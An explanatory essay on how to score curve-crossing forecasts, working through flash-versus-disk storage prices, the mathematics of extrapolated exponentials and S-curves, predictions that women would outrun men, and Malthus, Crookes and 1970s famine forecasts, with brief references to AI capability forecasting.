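# The track record of curve-crossing arguments in technology and AI forecasting

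## What is a curve-crossing argument, and how can one be scored?

A curve-crossing argument is an inference that one quantity must overtake another, usually by some date, because it is growing faster. People have made such arguments about population and food, oil demand and supply, new technologies and the ones they replace, and machines and human abilities. Making one takes little more than extending two trends, but scoring it afterwards is harder because the same forecast can be right in one respect and wrong in another.

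Computer storage is a small example. Hard disks are cheap, while flash drives are faster but cost more per terabyte (a trillion bytes). *Six Important Storage Premises Around NAND Flash and Tape Replacing HDD* (Floyer, 2021) forecast when flash would become cheaper than disk. Flash had cost 36.9 times as much as disk in 2013 and 5.8 times as much in 2020, and Floyer expected the ratio to reach one during 2026. Floyer considered price the disk's only remaining advantage, so equal prices would mean "game over for HDD" (hard disk drives). Instead, the technology news site Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that flash cost about 18.6 times as much as disk, because the AI boom had sharply increased demand for fast storage. That figure comes from an index of business drive prices compiled by the storage vendor Vdura, whereas Floyer had forecast consumer drive prices. The two ratios are not strictly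 comparable, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that consumer flash still costs more than disk.

### The four premises

Floyer's forecast needed four premises, and so does every other curve-crossing argument:

1. The rising curve keeps its pace.
2. The slower curve stays slow.
3. Both curves use the same units.
4. The crossing has the consequence that the forecaster claims for it.

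In the storage case, the rising curve is the amount of flash that a dollar buys, and the slower curve is the amount of disk. Floyer used Wright's law to argue that flash would keep its pace. Under this law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright formulated in 1936, each doubling of the total units ever produced cuts the cost per unit by a constant percentage. Factories were making more flash every year, so its cost should have kept falling. Then AI companies began to compete for flash, and the price of a 30-terabyte flash drive for businesses rose from $3,460 to $22,600 in a year.

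Floyer also had a reason to think that disks would stay slow to improve. Their makers were developing heat-assisted recording, a way to pack data more densely, but on Floyer's admittedly rough model a manufacturer in a shrinking market would need nine years to earn back the cost of introducing it. Floyer concluded that the technique would probably never come to market. In June 2025 the disk maker Seagate showed investors a roadmap that relied on that very technique to reach 150-terabyte drives in about a decade, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Is There Still a Future for Hard Disk Drives?*

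Whether the curves had crossed depended on which cost a buyer looked at. Besides the price per terabyte, Floyer calculated what a large storage system would cost over ten years, accounting for power, floor space, staff and data compression. On that measure flash was already cheaper in 2021, at $24.0 million against $54.3 million for disks. By Floyer's count, flash had also already overtaken disk in total capacity shipped. That crossing did not end demand for disks, and Semiconductor Engineering's figures from 2025 imply a disk market of roughly $57 billion in 2030.

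### How the curves grow

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. The doubling time is how long a quantity growing this way takes to double, which is a little more than seven years at 10% a year. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, compared with twofold for one that doubles every ten years. The growth gap is the difference between two growth rates, and it determines how fast the faster-growing quantity gains on the slower one. Between 2013 and 2020 the ratio of flash to disk prices fell by about 23% a year. At that pace the two prices would have been equal in about 2027, close to Floyer's date.

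Costs can fall exponentially too. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, but that the percentage differs greatly between technologies. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, which halves it every six or seven years. The price of coal had fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. A forecaster who plots both prices on one chart may be tempted to predict when they will cross.

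The chart is usually logarithmic, meaning that equal distances on its scale represent equal multiplications (10, 100, 1,000) rather than equal amounts (10, 20, 30). Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, steeper when the growth is faster, and two straight lines with different slopes always meet somewhere if extended far enough. Such a drawing often doesn't fix the date of the crossing very firmly. Floyer found 2026 by extending a line on a logarithmic graph down to the level marked 1.

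Real curves bend, often because of diminishing returns, where each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before. One worker on a field may harvest ten sacks of grain, a second may add six and a third only three. Wright's law also implies diminishing returns. A factory that has made 1,000 units must make 1,000 more to cut its unit cost by a certain percentage, then 2,000 more to cut it by the same percentage again, then 4,000. Costs keep falling at a steady rate only as long as production keeps growing exponentially.

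Growth may also run into a ceiling. The logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (sigmoid is another word for S-shaped) gives epidemics as the classic case, since an infection runs out of people to infect. Suppose one person in a village of 1,000 catches a disease whose cases at first double every week. After five weeks, a logistic curve gives 31 cases and pure exponential growth gives 32. After ten weeks the figures are 506 and 1,024, and after fifteen they are 970 and 32,768. For the first month or so, no one could tell the two curves apart from the case counts alone, but someone who also knew the size of the village could.

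Knowing that a curve has a ceiling is much less useful than knowing where the ceiling is. Forecasters who estimate the ceiling from the early part of the curve tend to put it too low. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) found that this bias can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible.

### Three forms of the argument

In the oldest form of the argument, demand overtakes supply. Examples include Thomas Malthus's 1798 warning that population would outgrow food and the forecasts that oil would run short. These curves can hardly cross, because people can't burn more oil than is pumped, except by drawing on stocks, so the forecaster is really predicting a shortage. A shortage raises the price, which discourages buyers and encourages producers, so the two curves affect each other as they approach. A forecaster who extends each curve separately leaves that out.

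When a new technology overtakes an old one, by contrast, both lines can continue past the crossing point, and anyone can observe which is ahead. The main doubt is whether the older technology will stay the same. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by estimating the probability that solar modules would undercut a competitor by a given year, where most writers would have named the year. To find out how large their errors were likely to be, they used hindcasts, in which they forecast from a past date with only the data available then and compared the result with what happened.

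In the most common form of the argument in discussions of AI, a rising curve reaches a fixed mark, usually human performance. Astral Codex Ten describes the typical picture as a line of AI capabilities climbing towards a level marked "High", and the typical retort as the same line flattening out just below it. The premise about the slower curve needs almost no defence here, because a fixed mark does not move. The difficulty is in finding a scale on which both a machine and a person have a score, and then showing that an equal score means equal ability at whatever the forecast is about.

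### Four verdicts

A single grade of "right" or "wrong" hides too much, so each forecast needs four verdicts. The table applies them to Floyer's.

| Verdict | Question | Flash against disk, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Did the rising curve pass the slower one, in the forecaster's own units? | No |
| Date | Did it do so close to the predicted time? | Almost certainly a miss, though the margin for error runs to about the end of 2027 |
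| Mechanism | Did the cause that the forecaster named bring the crossing about? | Nothing to judge without a crossing |
| Consequence | Did the predicted result follow? | No; disks remain the cheap way to store data in bulk |

To decide whether a crossing happened, graders have to agree on what was supposed to cross. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade 81 forecasts for 2020. Kott and Perconti noticed that a prediction about a technology could refer to a component, a complete system in its users' hands, or an ability that some unspecified system would provide. In this sense, a computer chip as fast as a brain would be a component, and a machine that does a person's job would be a system. They also allowed partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a technology that had arrived with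 only some of its predicted functions. Partial credit is reasonable too when a crossing occurs for some uses and not for others.

The predicted date can be scored with a rule from Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Mullins distinguished "realization" (whether the event had happened) from "success", which required it to happen within 30% of the forecast's span on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event comes between 1997 and 2003. The rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts, up to thirty years either way for one made a century ahead, so Mullins also recorded the signed error in years, such as minus three for an event that came three years early.

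Few forecasts pass this test. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study that used the same rule, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), in which technology forecasts succeeded about 38% of the time at horizons of up to ten years and 14% beyond that. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur and quantitative methods were best at predicting when, which is a good reason to score the two separately. *Futurism's Track Record*, an online post, gives the impression that futurists often predict dates that are too early, but Mullins, who analysed 423 forecasts, found errors about equally common in both directions. Mullins's count deserves more weight than the post's impression, although Mullins's team could verify only 57% of the forecasts that were specific enough to assess.

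Scoring the date separately also keeps experts from excusing a missed forecast as "off on timing", one of the defences listed in CXO Advisory's summary of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on expert judgement. PriceG2's *When Will SSD Have Same Price as HDD* predicted that flash and disk prices would meet in 2013 and then, after prices rose slightly, in 2014 or later. SiliconANGLE (2015) reported that Floyer expected it in 2016. The next predicted date was 2026. If flash does become cheaper than disk one day, the crossing will count as a pass, but each of those dates will still count as a miss.

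Judging the mechanism avoids giving a forecast credit for being right by luck. Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that buyers were struggling to secure hard disks through 2027. If that scarcity drove the price of disks above the price of flash next year, Floyer's crossing would happen roughly on time, but not because of Wright's law. The crossing would then be no reason to trust the next forecast based on Wright's law.

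The consequences of a crossing can come decades after it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, separates when AI gains a capability from when it is deployed and when it transforms society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

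Even with four verdicts, graders will disagree. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy on a list of 147 predictions, but Luu, in *futurist predictions*, graded the list Diamandis had cited and arrived at 7%. Much of the disagreement comes from vague wording. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which is true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Curve-crossing arguments are less vague than most forecasts because they usually name two quantities and a year. Their vaguest part is the consequence. "Game over", for example, could mean that disk sales stop or only that they shrink.

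### Why the famous cases mislead

Muehlhauser observed that people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few old predictions that look prescient, and people who doubt it list a few that failed badly. Neither list is a representative sample, because forecasts become famous when they are spectacularly wrong or surprisingly right, while a crossing that arrived roughly as expected gets little attention.

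Some researchers have tried to choose forecasters without knowing how accurate their predictions were. The essay *the track record of futurists seems fine* describes a study that chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories, and then scored their non-fiction predictions. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35%. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Luu then had to pick some better forecasters from memory for comparison, and admits that this reintroduced selection bias.

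The problem is even worse in AI. Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against, so older cases have to be used instead. Counting the hits and misses among those cases doesn't give a reliable success rate for a new forecast, but we can still learn from each case which of its premises failed.

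## When does the mathematics guarantee a crossing, and how well does it fix the date?

Two of the four premises are that the rising curve keeps its pace and that the slower curve stays slow. If both hold exactly, algebra is enough to work out whether and when the curves meet. But a forecaster has to estimate the growth rates from a limited stretch of data, and small errors in those estimates can move the date by decades.

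### Lines and exponentials

An exponential curve eventually overtakes any straight line. For example, a line might start at 1,000 and gain 1,000 a year, while another quantity starts at 1 and grows by 10% a year. The line's yearly gain shrinks as a percentage of its size, from 100% in the first year to about 1% after a century. Once that percentage drops below 10, the exponential starts to catch up in relative terms, and it passes the line after about 123 years. Starting the line a thousand times higher and making it climb a thousand times faster would delay the crossing by only 78 years.

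Two exponentials don't always meet. Call the rising curve A and the slower one B, with sizes A₀ and B₀ today (B₀ being the larger) and growth rates a and b. After t years they have reached A₀eᵃᵗ and B₀eᵇᵗ, where e is a constant of about 2.718. A rate of 0.35 in this notation means growth by about 42% a year. The curves meet when the two expressions are equal, which happens when e⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾ᵗ = B₀/A₀. Taking natural logarithms (ln, the operation that undoes raising e to a power) gives the crossing date:

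t∗ = ln(B₀/A₀) / (a − b)

The denominator is the growth gap, and its sign determines whether a crossing lies ahead. If a is larger than b, the curves will meet. If the rates are equal, the ratio between the curves never changes. If a is smaller than b, the formula gives a negative number, so any meeting was in the past and the curves are now moving apart. For a fixed mark, b is zero, so any steady exponential growth eventually reaches it.

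The table gives the number of years until the curves cross when the slower curve starts a thousand or ten thousand times ahead.

| Growth gap per year | Thousandfold lead | Ten-thousandfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 20 years | 26 years |
| 0.25 | 28 years | 37 years |
| 0.05 | 138 years | 184 years |

The lead enters the formula only through its logarithm, so misjudging it by a factor of ten shifts the crossing date by less than seven years when the growth gap is 0.35. Errors in the growth gap matter more, especially when the gap is small. With a thousandfold lead, lowering the gap from 0.35 to 0.25 delays the crossing by eight years, while lowering it from 0.15 to 0.05 delays it by 92. The growth gap is also the difference between two estimates, so it is affected by errors in both. If the estimated growth rates are 0.15 and 0.10, and each could be wrong by 0.03, the gap could be anywhere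 from 0.11 to −0.01. The same lead could then vanish in as little as 63 years or never.

### Straight lines that depend on growing inputs

Some trends are steady only because people keep increasing the input. If each doubling of a budget adds three points to some measure of performance, returns are logarithmic, a strong form of diminishing returns in which equal gains require multiplying the input by equal factors. If performance is S₀ + k ln(I/I₀), where I is the input and k a constant, and the input grows exponentially from I₀ at rate g, then performance at time t is S₀ + kgt, a straight line.

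Suppose performance is 40 and must reach 70, which takes ten doublings of the budget. If the budget doubles every year, performance rises by three points a year and reaches 70 in ten years, when the budget is 1,024 times its original size. Now suppose the budget stops doubling after five years, at 32 times its original size, and then grows by that same amount each year. The last fifteen points then take 31 years instead of five. If the budget instead stays flat after year five, performance never reaches 70. Performance over the first five years is the same in all three cases, so a chart of that period can't distinguish them.

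Wright's law works in the same way, with the logarithm of cost in place of performance. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) show in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that if total production grows at a constant rate, forecasts from Wright's law are identical to forecasts from a plain exponential trend in time. In their data on 51 products and technologies, production had mostly followed a fairly smooth exponential, and the two methods predicted costs about equally well. The forecasts differ once production growth changes. Lafond and colleagues also gave Wright's law the true production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

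### Why early data hide the ceiling

Even a trend with no such dependence may be the early part of a logistic curve. *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for inferring genetic interactions in yeast* (2014) uses this curve for yeast growth, giving a quantity x with ceiling K a relative growth rate of r(1 − x/K). Far below the ceiling, 1 − x/K is almost 1, so growth is almost exponential. At 10% of the ceiling, the relative growth rate is still 90% of r.

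If E is the exponential that the quantity would have followed with no ceiling, the solution of this equation satisfies x = E(1 − x/K). The percentage by which the curve falls short of the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling the curve is 1% below the exponential, at 10% it is 10% below, and at half the ceiling, roughly where the village epidemic stood after ten weeks, it is 50% below.

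A shortfall of 10% is easy to miss in real data. The price of solar modules typically strayed from its trend by about 15% in a single year. Suppose two logistic curves start out together, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000. Only the second will ever cross a threshold of 2,000, but when the first has reached 100, the second has reached only 110.

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) recovered the growth rate of a logistic curve from its early and middle data, but the plausible range for the ceiling was extremely wide. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that S-curves often fit past data impressively but forecast badly unless the data span the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating. On a logistic curve, this happens at half the ceiling. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, similarly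 concluded that no one can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives.

Early data can't show where the ceiling is, so they can't show that it is near. Every exponential bends eventually but, as Astral Codex Ten points out, not necessarily when someone is analysing it. Official forecasters of solar power repeatedly expected growth to level off sooner than it did, and researchers have disagreed about whether curves fitted to AI progress show that it will soon level off.

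### How far off are extended trends?

If a forecaster can't know whether a trend will hold, the next best thing is to know how often such trends have held. Farmer and Lafond set out to measure this for the cost of technologies. The usual method draws the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs and treats every departure from the line as temporary. They assumed instead that costs follow a random walk with drift:

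ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock is random, and its effect is permanent because next year's change starts from this year's cost, shock included. The forecast starts from the latest cost and applies the average yearly change to each future year.

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polyester fibre, milk and Japanese beer, chosen mainly because data were available. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Costs fell by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 39% for transistors and 2% for milk. Technologies that improved faster tended to have more erratic yearly changes, so a large gap in growth rates often comes with more noise.

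The 13 technologies Farmer and Lafond dropped included crude oil, motor gasoline, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They chose the 53 they kept by looking at each complete record, which no one making a forecast partway through could have done. Their results therefore show how well a forecaster can extend the trend of a technology that went on to improve overall, but not how often a promising technology stops improving. Nuclear power was once promising, but Farmer and Lafond cite a study which found that forecasts of its costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

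To test the method they made hindcasts from every possible year. Each time they estimated the drift from the five latest yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year on record. That gave 8,212 forecasts, of which they mostly used the 6,391 that reached no more than 20 years ahead. In theory the average squared error should grow in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes behind the estimate. The term τ comes from shocks that accumulate on the way. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which does more harm the further ahead the forecaster extends it. With five yearly changes, the typical error of a 20-year forecast is about nine times that of a one-year forecast.

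The hindcast errors grew at the predicted pace, but the squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version implies. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and set it to match the size of the errors. The predicted spread of errors then agreed well with the actual one. Forecasts based on more years of data were more accurate, at least up to the 16 yearly changes they tested. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast, although far fewer technologies had records that long. If that bias is real, crossing dates based on long extrapolations will tend to be too early.

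Once the size of the forecast errors is known, we can calculate the probability that one technology will be cheaper than another in any given year. Farmer and Lafond illustrated this with solar modules, whose cost had been falling by about 10% a year, and an imaginary competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper on average. The crossing formula gives ln(3)/0.10, or 11 years, so the two costs should meet in 2024, but that is only the year when solar has a 50% chance of being cheaper. If the competitor's cost stays constant, their formula gives solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper in 2018 and a 78% chance in 2033, nine years after the expected crossing, even though the forecast uses 33 years of data on a technology that had improved steadily. If the competitor's cost also fluctuates, the 50% point stays at 2024 but the probabilities spread more widely around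 it.

### When women were to outrun men

Two letters to *Nature* extrapolated trends in running and predicted that women would overtake men. Running is a good test of the growth premises because the units are straightforward and anyone can look up the results.

Whipp and Ward (1992), in *Will women soon outrun men?*, plotted the average speed of world-record runs decade by decade. At distances from 200 to 10,000 metres, men's record speeds had risen by 5.7 to 7.6 metres per minute each decade. Women's had risen by 14.0 to 17.9 at distances from 200 to 1,500 metres. In the marathon, the rates were 9.2 for men and 37.8 for women. When extended forward, the marathon lines met in 1998 at a time of 2:01:59, and the lines for the shorter events met in the first half of the twenty-first century. Whipp and Ward knew that none of the women who then held these records could have met the men's qualifying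 standard for the 1992 Olympics, but they gave more weight to the rates of improvement.

The marathon crossing did not happen. The men's record did not reach 2:01:59 until 2018, twenty years after the predicted date, and the women's record is still almost eight minutes slower than that. Sabastian Sawe lowered the men's record to 1:59:30 in April 2026 (World Athletics, *Ratified*, 2026). The women's record in September was 2:09:56 (World Athletics, *Assefa holds on for 2:11:04 as Adola regains Berlin crown*, 2026), so the men's record speed is 8.7% higher. This figure may understate the gap, because Ruth Chepngetich, who set the women's record in 2024, received a three-year doping ban in 2025. Her record stands because she set it before the positive test (BBC, *Marathon record holder Chepngetich given three-year ban*). The best time from a women-only race, where no men can set the pace, is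 2:15:41, and the men's record speed is 13.5% higher than that.

The crossings predicted for the shorter events are not due until the middle of the century, but the gap between men's and women's records has stopped closing. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, calculated that the average gap in Olympic running events was 10.2% in January 1990 and 11.2% in January 2024.

The other letter, *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?* (Tatem, Guerra and colleagues, 2004), fitted straight lines to a century of winning times in the Olympic 100 metres. The lines met at the 2156 Games, with the women's winner at 8.079 seconds and the men's at 8.098. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2064 to 2788. It is wide, and extends much further on the late side, for the same reason that small growth gaps gave such uncertain dates earlier. With straight lines, the time to the crossing is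 today's difference divided by the speed at which it shrinks. On the fitted lines, the difference was 0.84 seconds in 2008 and shrinking by about 0.006 seconds a year. If it shrank by 0.002 seconds a year less, the crossing would come some 75 years later.

New data soon had an effect of that size. Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a teaching case on misleading statistics, added the results of the next three Olympics. All of them fell within the intervals that Tatem and colleagues had given, so the extrapolation appeared to work for twelve years. But the women's times were well above the fitted line, and refitting it delayed the crossing by more than eighty years. The case study also reprints a reply from Kenneth Rice, who noted that the straight lines predict winning times below zero seconds in about 2636.

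Tatem's group may not have meant the date seriously. HealthDay's *Women Will Outsprint Men at 100 Meters -- Maybe* reported that Tatem was wary of the prediction, and *Calling Bullshit* suggests it may have been a joke. Rohrer blames researcher bias for both letters. Whipp, though, seems to have trusted a good fit over common sense. According to the Roanoke Times, he told reporters that the result would have seemed inconceivable without the data.

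Whipp and Ward's line fit well because of the period it covered. They sampled the records at ten-year intervals up to 1985. Rohrer explains that women's marathon times improved very fast in the 1970s and early 1980s because women were gaining chances to compete and to earn money from running. Most of the improvement in women's performance came in those early decades, according to *Physiological Basis of Sex Differences in Human Performance and Exercise‐Associated Pathology*, and the Olympics had no women's marathon until 1984. Opening the sport to women was a one-time change. By 1992 the women's marathon record had stood for nearly seven years, but a line through one point per decade could not show that.

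Drugs may have steepened the women's curve as well. *Expanding the Gap* suggests that the narrower gap in sprinting in the 1980s may reflect doping before random testing began in 1989, since male athletes may gain less from doping because they already have high testosterone. Tatem and colleagues looked for this effect in the Olympic times and found no sign of it, but their test was weak because they had only one winning time every four years. Among the world's top 20 sprinters over 100 metres, the gap stayed between 9.75% and 11% from 2001 to 2020.

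In their letters, Whipp and Ward assumed that speed rises in a straight line, while Tatem and colleagues assumed that finishing times fall in one. Rohrer points out that these can't both be true, because time is distance divided by speed. Either line fits well enough over a few decades, but over several centuries the line for speed leads to ever faster runners, while the line for finishing times drops below zero.

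Curves that level off at a limit need not cross. *Female running performances are unlikely to equal men's* summarises a 2006 analysis in which Nevill and Whyte found that a flattened S-curve described the middle- and long-distance records better than straight lines. *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games* fitted the Olympic 100 metres with a limiting time for each sex and predicted that women would always be slower, with the gap settling at about 14%. Its estimate of the women's limit was much less certain than the men's, because it had results from 19 Games for women and 26 for men.

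## Did population outgrow the food supply?

Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* anonymously in 1798. He argued that unchecked population grows geometrically (his term for exponential growth), while the food supply grows only arithmetically, in a straight line. If both trends continue, the two curves are certain to cross.

### The two series

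Malthus based his population growth rate on the United States, where by his account the population had doubled in twenty-five years, or about 2.8% a year. He assumed that food production could rise every twenty-five years by the amount the earth produced in 1798, which he thought was more than any human effort could achieve. As an illustration, he started from a world population of one billion. The table continues both series from 1798, in billions of people, beside rounded estimates of the actual population.

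| Year | Unchecked population | People the food could support | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1798 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1848 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 1898 | 16 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 1948 | 64 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 1998 | 256 | 9 | 6.0 |
| 2023 | 512 | 10 | 8.1 |

Malthus gives the ratio of population to food in the last row, 512 to 10 after "two centuries and a quarter". His figure for food has turned out to be a good guess. The historian Bret Devereaux (2025) writes in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* that farmers can already grow enough for 10.5 billion people. But Malthus's figure for unchecked population is 63 times the real one.

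Malthus never expected the population to reach 512 billion, because he thought it couldn't outgrow the food supply for long. He named two kinds of check on population. The positive check raises deaths, through hunger and the diseases of poverty. The preventive check lowers births, as when a couple put off marriage because they don't expect to be able to support a family. In the first edition he traced both to misery or vice. The French philosopher Condorcet had expected population to outgrow the food supply only in the distant future, but Malthus answered that the checks had been at work throughout history.

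Malthus's essay contains no crossing date to score. It predicts that any gain in food will lead to population growth, leaving most people about as poor as before. Later writers call this the Malthusian trap.

Malthus put his name to the second edition in 1803 and kept expanding the work until the sixth, in 1826. The main change to the argument was a new preventive check, "moral restraint", which meant marrying late and staying chaste until then. This made the conclusion less bleak, since people could escape misery by choosing to have fewer children. But he didn't expect most people to do this, and he considered contraception a vice.

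### How well did it describe the world before 1800?

Malthus has a reasonable case for the past. The best evidence comes from the Black Death, which killed a large part of Europe's population from 1347. In England, labourers' real wages rose for about a century afterwards, when workers were scarce and land was plentiful, then fell in the sixteenth century as the population recovered. Devereaux accepts this as the clearest example of what he calls a Malthusian interaction.

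Devereaux objects to people who go further and treat the trap as a law. Commenters on his blog regularly tell him that it can't have mattered whether a peasant lived under Rome or Sparta, since a better-run society would soon have had more people and the same misery. He replies that "soon" could mean many centuries. Pre-industrial populations grew slowly, and a new farming method, more trade or a plague often arrived before they reached the ceiling. He adds that the great epidemics depended more on travel, crowded cities and unfamiliar germs than on hunger.

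He also points out that two societies can have the same amount of grain per person and still live differently. When each farm worker can feed more people, some of those people can make pots and tools or build aqueducts. A late medieval peasant seems to have owned more goods than a Roman one, even if the grain wage had not risen.

His argument from population growth is weaker. He takes the more or less continuous rise in world population after the invention of farming as a sign that population seldom reached the ceiling. But a population held at a slowly rising ceiling would also grow slowly and continuously, so the long rise is about as consistent with Malthus's view as with that of his critics. The evidence on wages and goods is a better test of the Malthusian trap.

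### Crookes and the wheat of 1931

A century after Malthus, the British chemist William Crookes predicted in *Address of the President before the British Association* that the world would run short of wheat after 1931. By his count, the number of people who lived mainly on wheat bread had grown from 371 million in 1871 to 516.5 million in 1898, or about 1.2% a year. Farmers were growing wheat on some 163 million acres, and Crookes concluded from a review of each producing country that the world could add about 100 million acres at most. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, the new land would feed the extra bread-eaters only until 1931.

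Crookes then explained how to avoid the famine. Wheat needs "fixed" nitrogen, meaning nitrogen combined with other elements, and the nitrogen in the air is not fixed. At Rothamsted, an English research farm, a field had yielded 11.9 bushels an acre without manure and 36.4 with nitrate of soda and other minerals. Raising the world's average to 20 bushels would meet the demand of the late 1920s without any new land. But it would take 12 million tons of nitrate a year, ten times what Chile, the main source, exported, and at that rate the Chilean deposits might last four years. Crookes therefore proposed making nitrate from air with electric sparks. He estimated that power from Niagara Falls could do it for £5 a ton, compared with £7 10s. for the Chilean product.

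There was no wheat famine in 1931. Wheat was so plentiful that its price had collapsed. Crookes was wrong partly because he had underestimated how much land would be used to grow wheat. He had mocked people's hopes for the Canadian prairies, where farmers then grew wheat on 1.3 million acres, but by the early 1930s Canada had about 25 million acres of it. World yields were still well below his 20 bushels an acre.

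Factories were making nitrogen fertiliser before 1931, but too little of it reached the great wheat plains by then to explain why the shortage Crookes predicted did not happen. Norwegian factories began making it in the 1900s by burning air in electric arcs, much as Crookes had suggested. That method lost out to one developed by the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia. Their first factory opened in 1913, and fertiliser made this way spread across the world after the Second World War. The average wheat yield is now above 50 bushels an acre, and by common estimates nearly half of humanity eats food grown with factory-made nitrogen.

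Crookes's warning may have drawn chemists and investors to the problem, and so helped to prove him wrong. It was well known. The Spectator compared it that September with the economist Stanley Jevons's prediction of a coal famine, and Crookes turned the address into a book, *The Wheat Problem*, which reached a third edition in 1917 with an answer to his critics. But he had told his audience that others had been trying to fix nitrogen for years, with partial success. Armies also wanted nitrates for explosives, and Germany had particular reason to worry because its supply came by sea from Chile. The research would probably have gone ahead without him, perhaps a little later.

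Crookes's forecast was better than its famine date alone suggests. He predicted famine only if yields stayed at 12.7 bushels, and he correctly identified nitrate from the air as the discovery that could raise the world's yield past thirty. He was wrong about how much land remained, which had looked like the safest part of his argument.

### The famines forecast for the 1970s

World population growth peaked in 1963 at 2.3% a year, according to the statistics site Our World in Data (2025). At that rate a population doubles in about thirty years, close to the twenty-five years Malthus assumed. Two books soon concluded, as Malthus would have, that population would outgrow the food supply.

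In *Famine 1975!*, published in 1967, the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, argued that poor countries would run out of food within about eight years and that the United States would not have enough grain to save them all. They proposed triage to decide which countries to help, and considered India among those beyond help.

The second was *The Population Bomb* (1968) by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, who later lost a bet on metal prices. Ehrlich argued that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the following decade, as Demsas (2026) recounts in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*.

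Famines in Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in the 1970s. War and bad government were major causes of several of them. The worst famine of the century killed tens of millions in China around 1960, before the two books came out, and had more to do with state policy than with population size. India, which the Paddocks had considered hopeless, roughly doubled its wheat harvest between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s.

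These forecasts were right about population but wrong about the food supply. The world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968 and 4.4 billion in 1980, roughly in line with the earlier trend. Plant breeders in Mexico had spent twenty years developing short, sturdy wheat that could carry heavy heads of grain with plenty of fertiliser, and India was already importing the seed before either book appeared. The two books therefore can't be defended as warnings that led to the new wheat.

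A forecast can do harm even if it is wrong. Ehrlich had urged the United States to back compulsory sterilisation in India. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised more than 8 million people, sometimes making ration cards conditional on the operation. Demsas objects that after Ehrlich's death in March 2026, the tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* put "failed predictions" in quotation marks and did not mention the sterilisation policy.

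### What happened to the two curves

Since 1961 the world's farmers have raised the average cereal yield from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare to a little over 4. Yields grew by an average of about 1.8% a year, slightly faster than population, so the extra grain came mostly from the same land. The food available per person rose from roughly 2,200 kilocalories a day to more than 2,900.

Malthus assumed that food would grow in a straight line. Over two centuries it did not, since most of the increase came after 1950. But since 1961 the world's cereal yields have followed a straight line surprisingly well, gaining about 45 kilograms per hectare each year. That was more than 3% of the yield at the start and is only about 1% now. Exponential population growth would have caught up with such a line. If population had grown by 2.3% every year from 1961, while yields gained their 45 kilograms on an unchanged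 area, grain per person would have risen until about 1975 and then fallen below its 1961 level by the mid-1990s.

Population growth also slowed, which helped keep population from outgrowing the food supply. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* reports that the growth rate has more than halved since its peak in 1963 and fell below 1% by 2020. Ehrlich was writing five years after the peak, too soon to recognise it.

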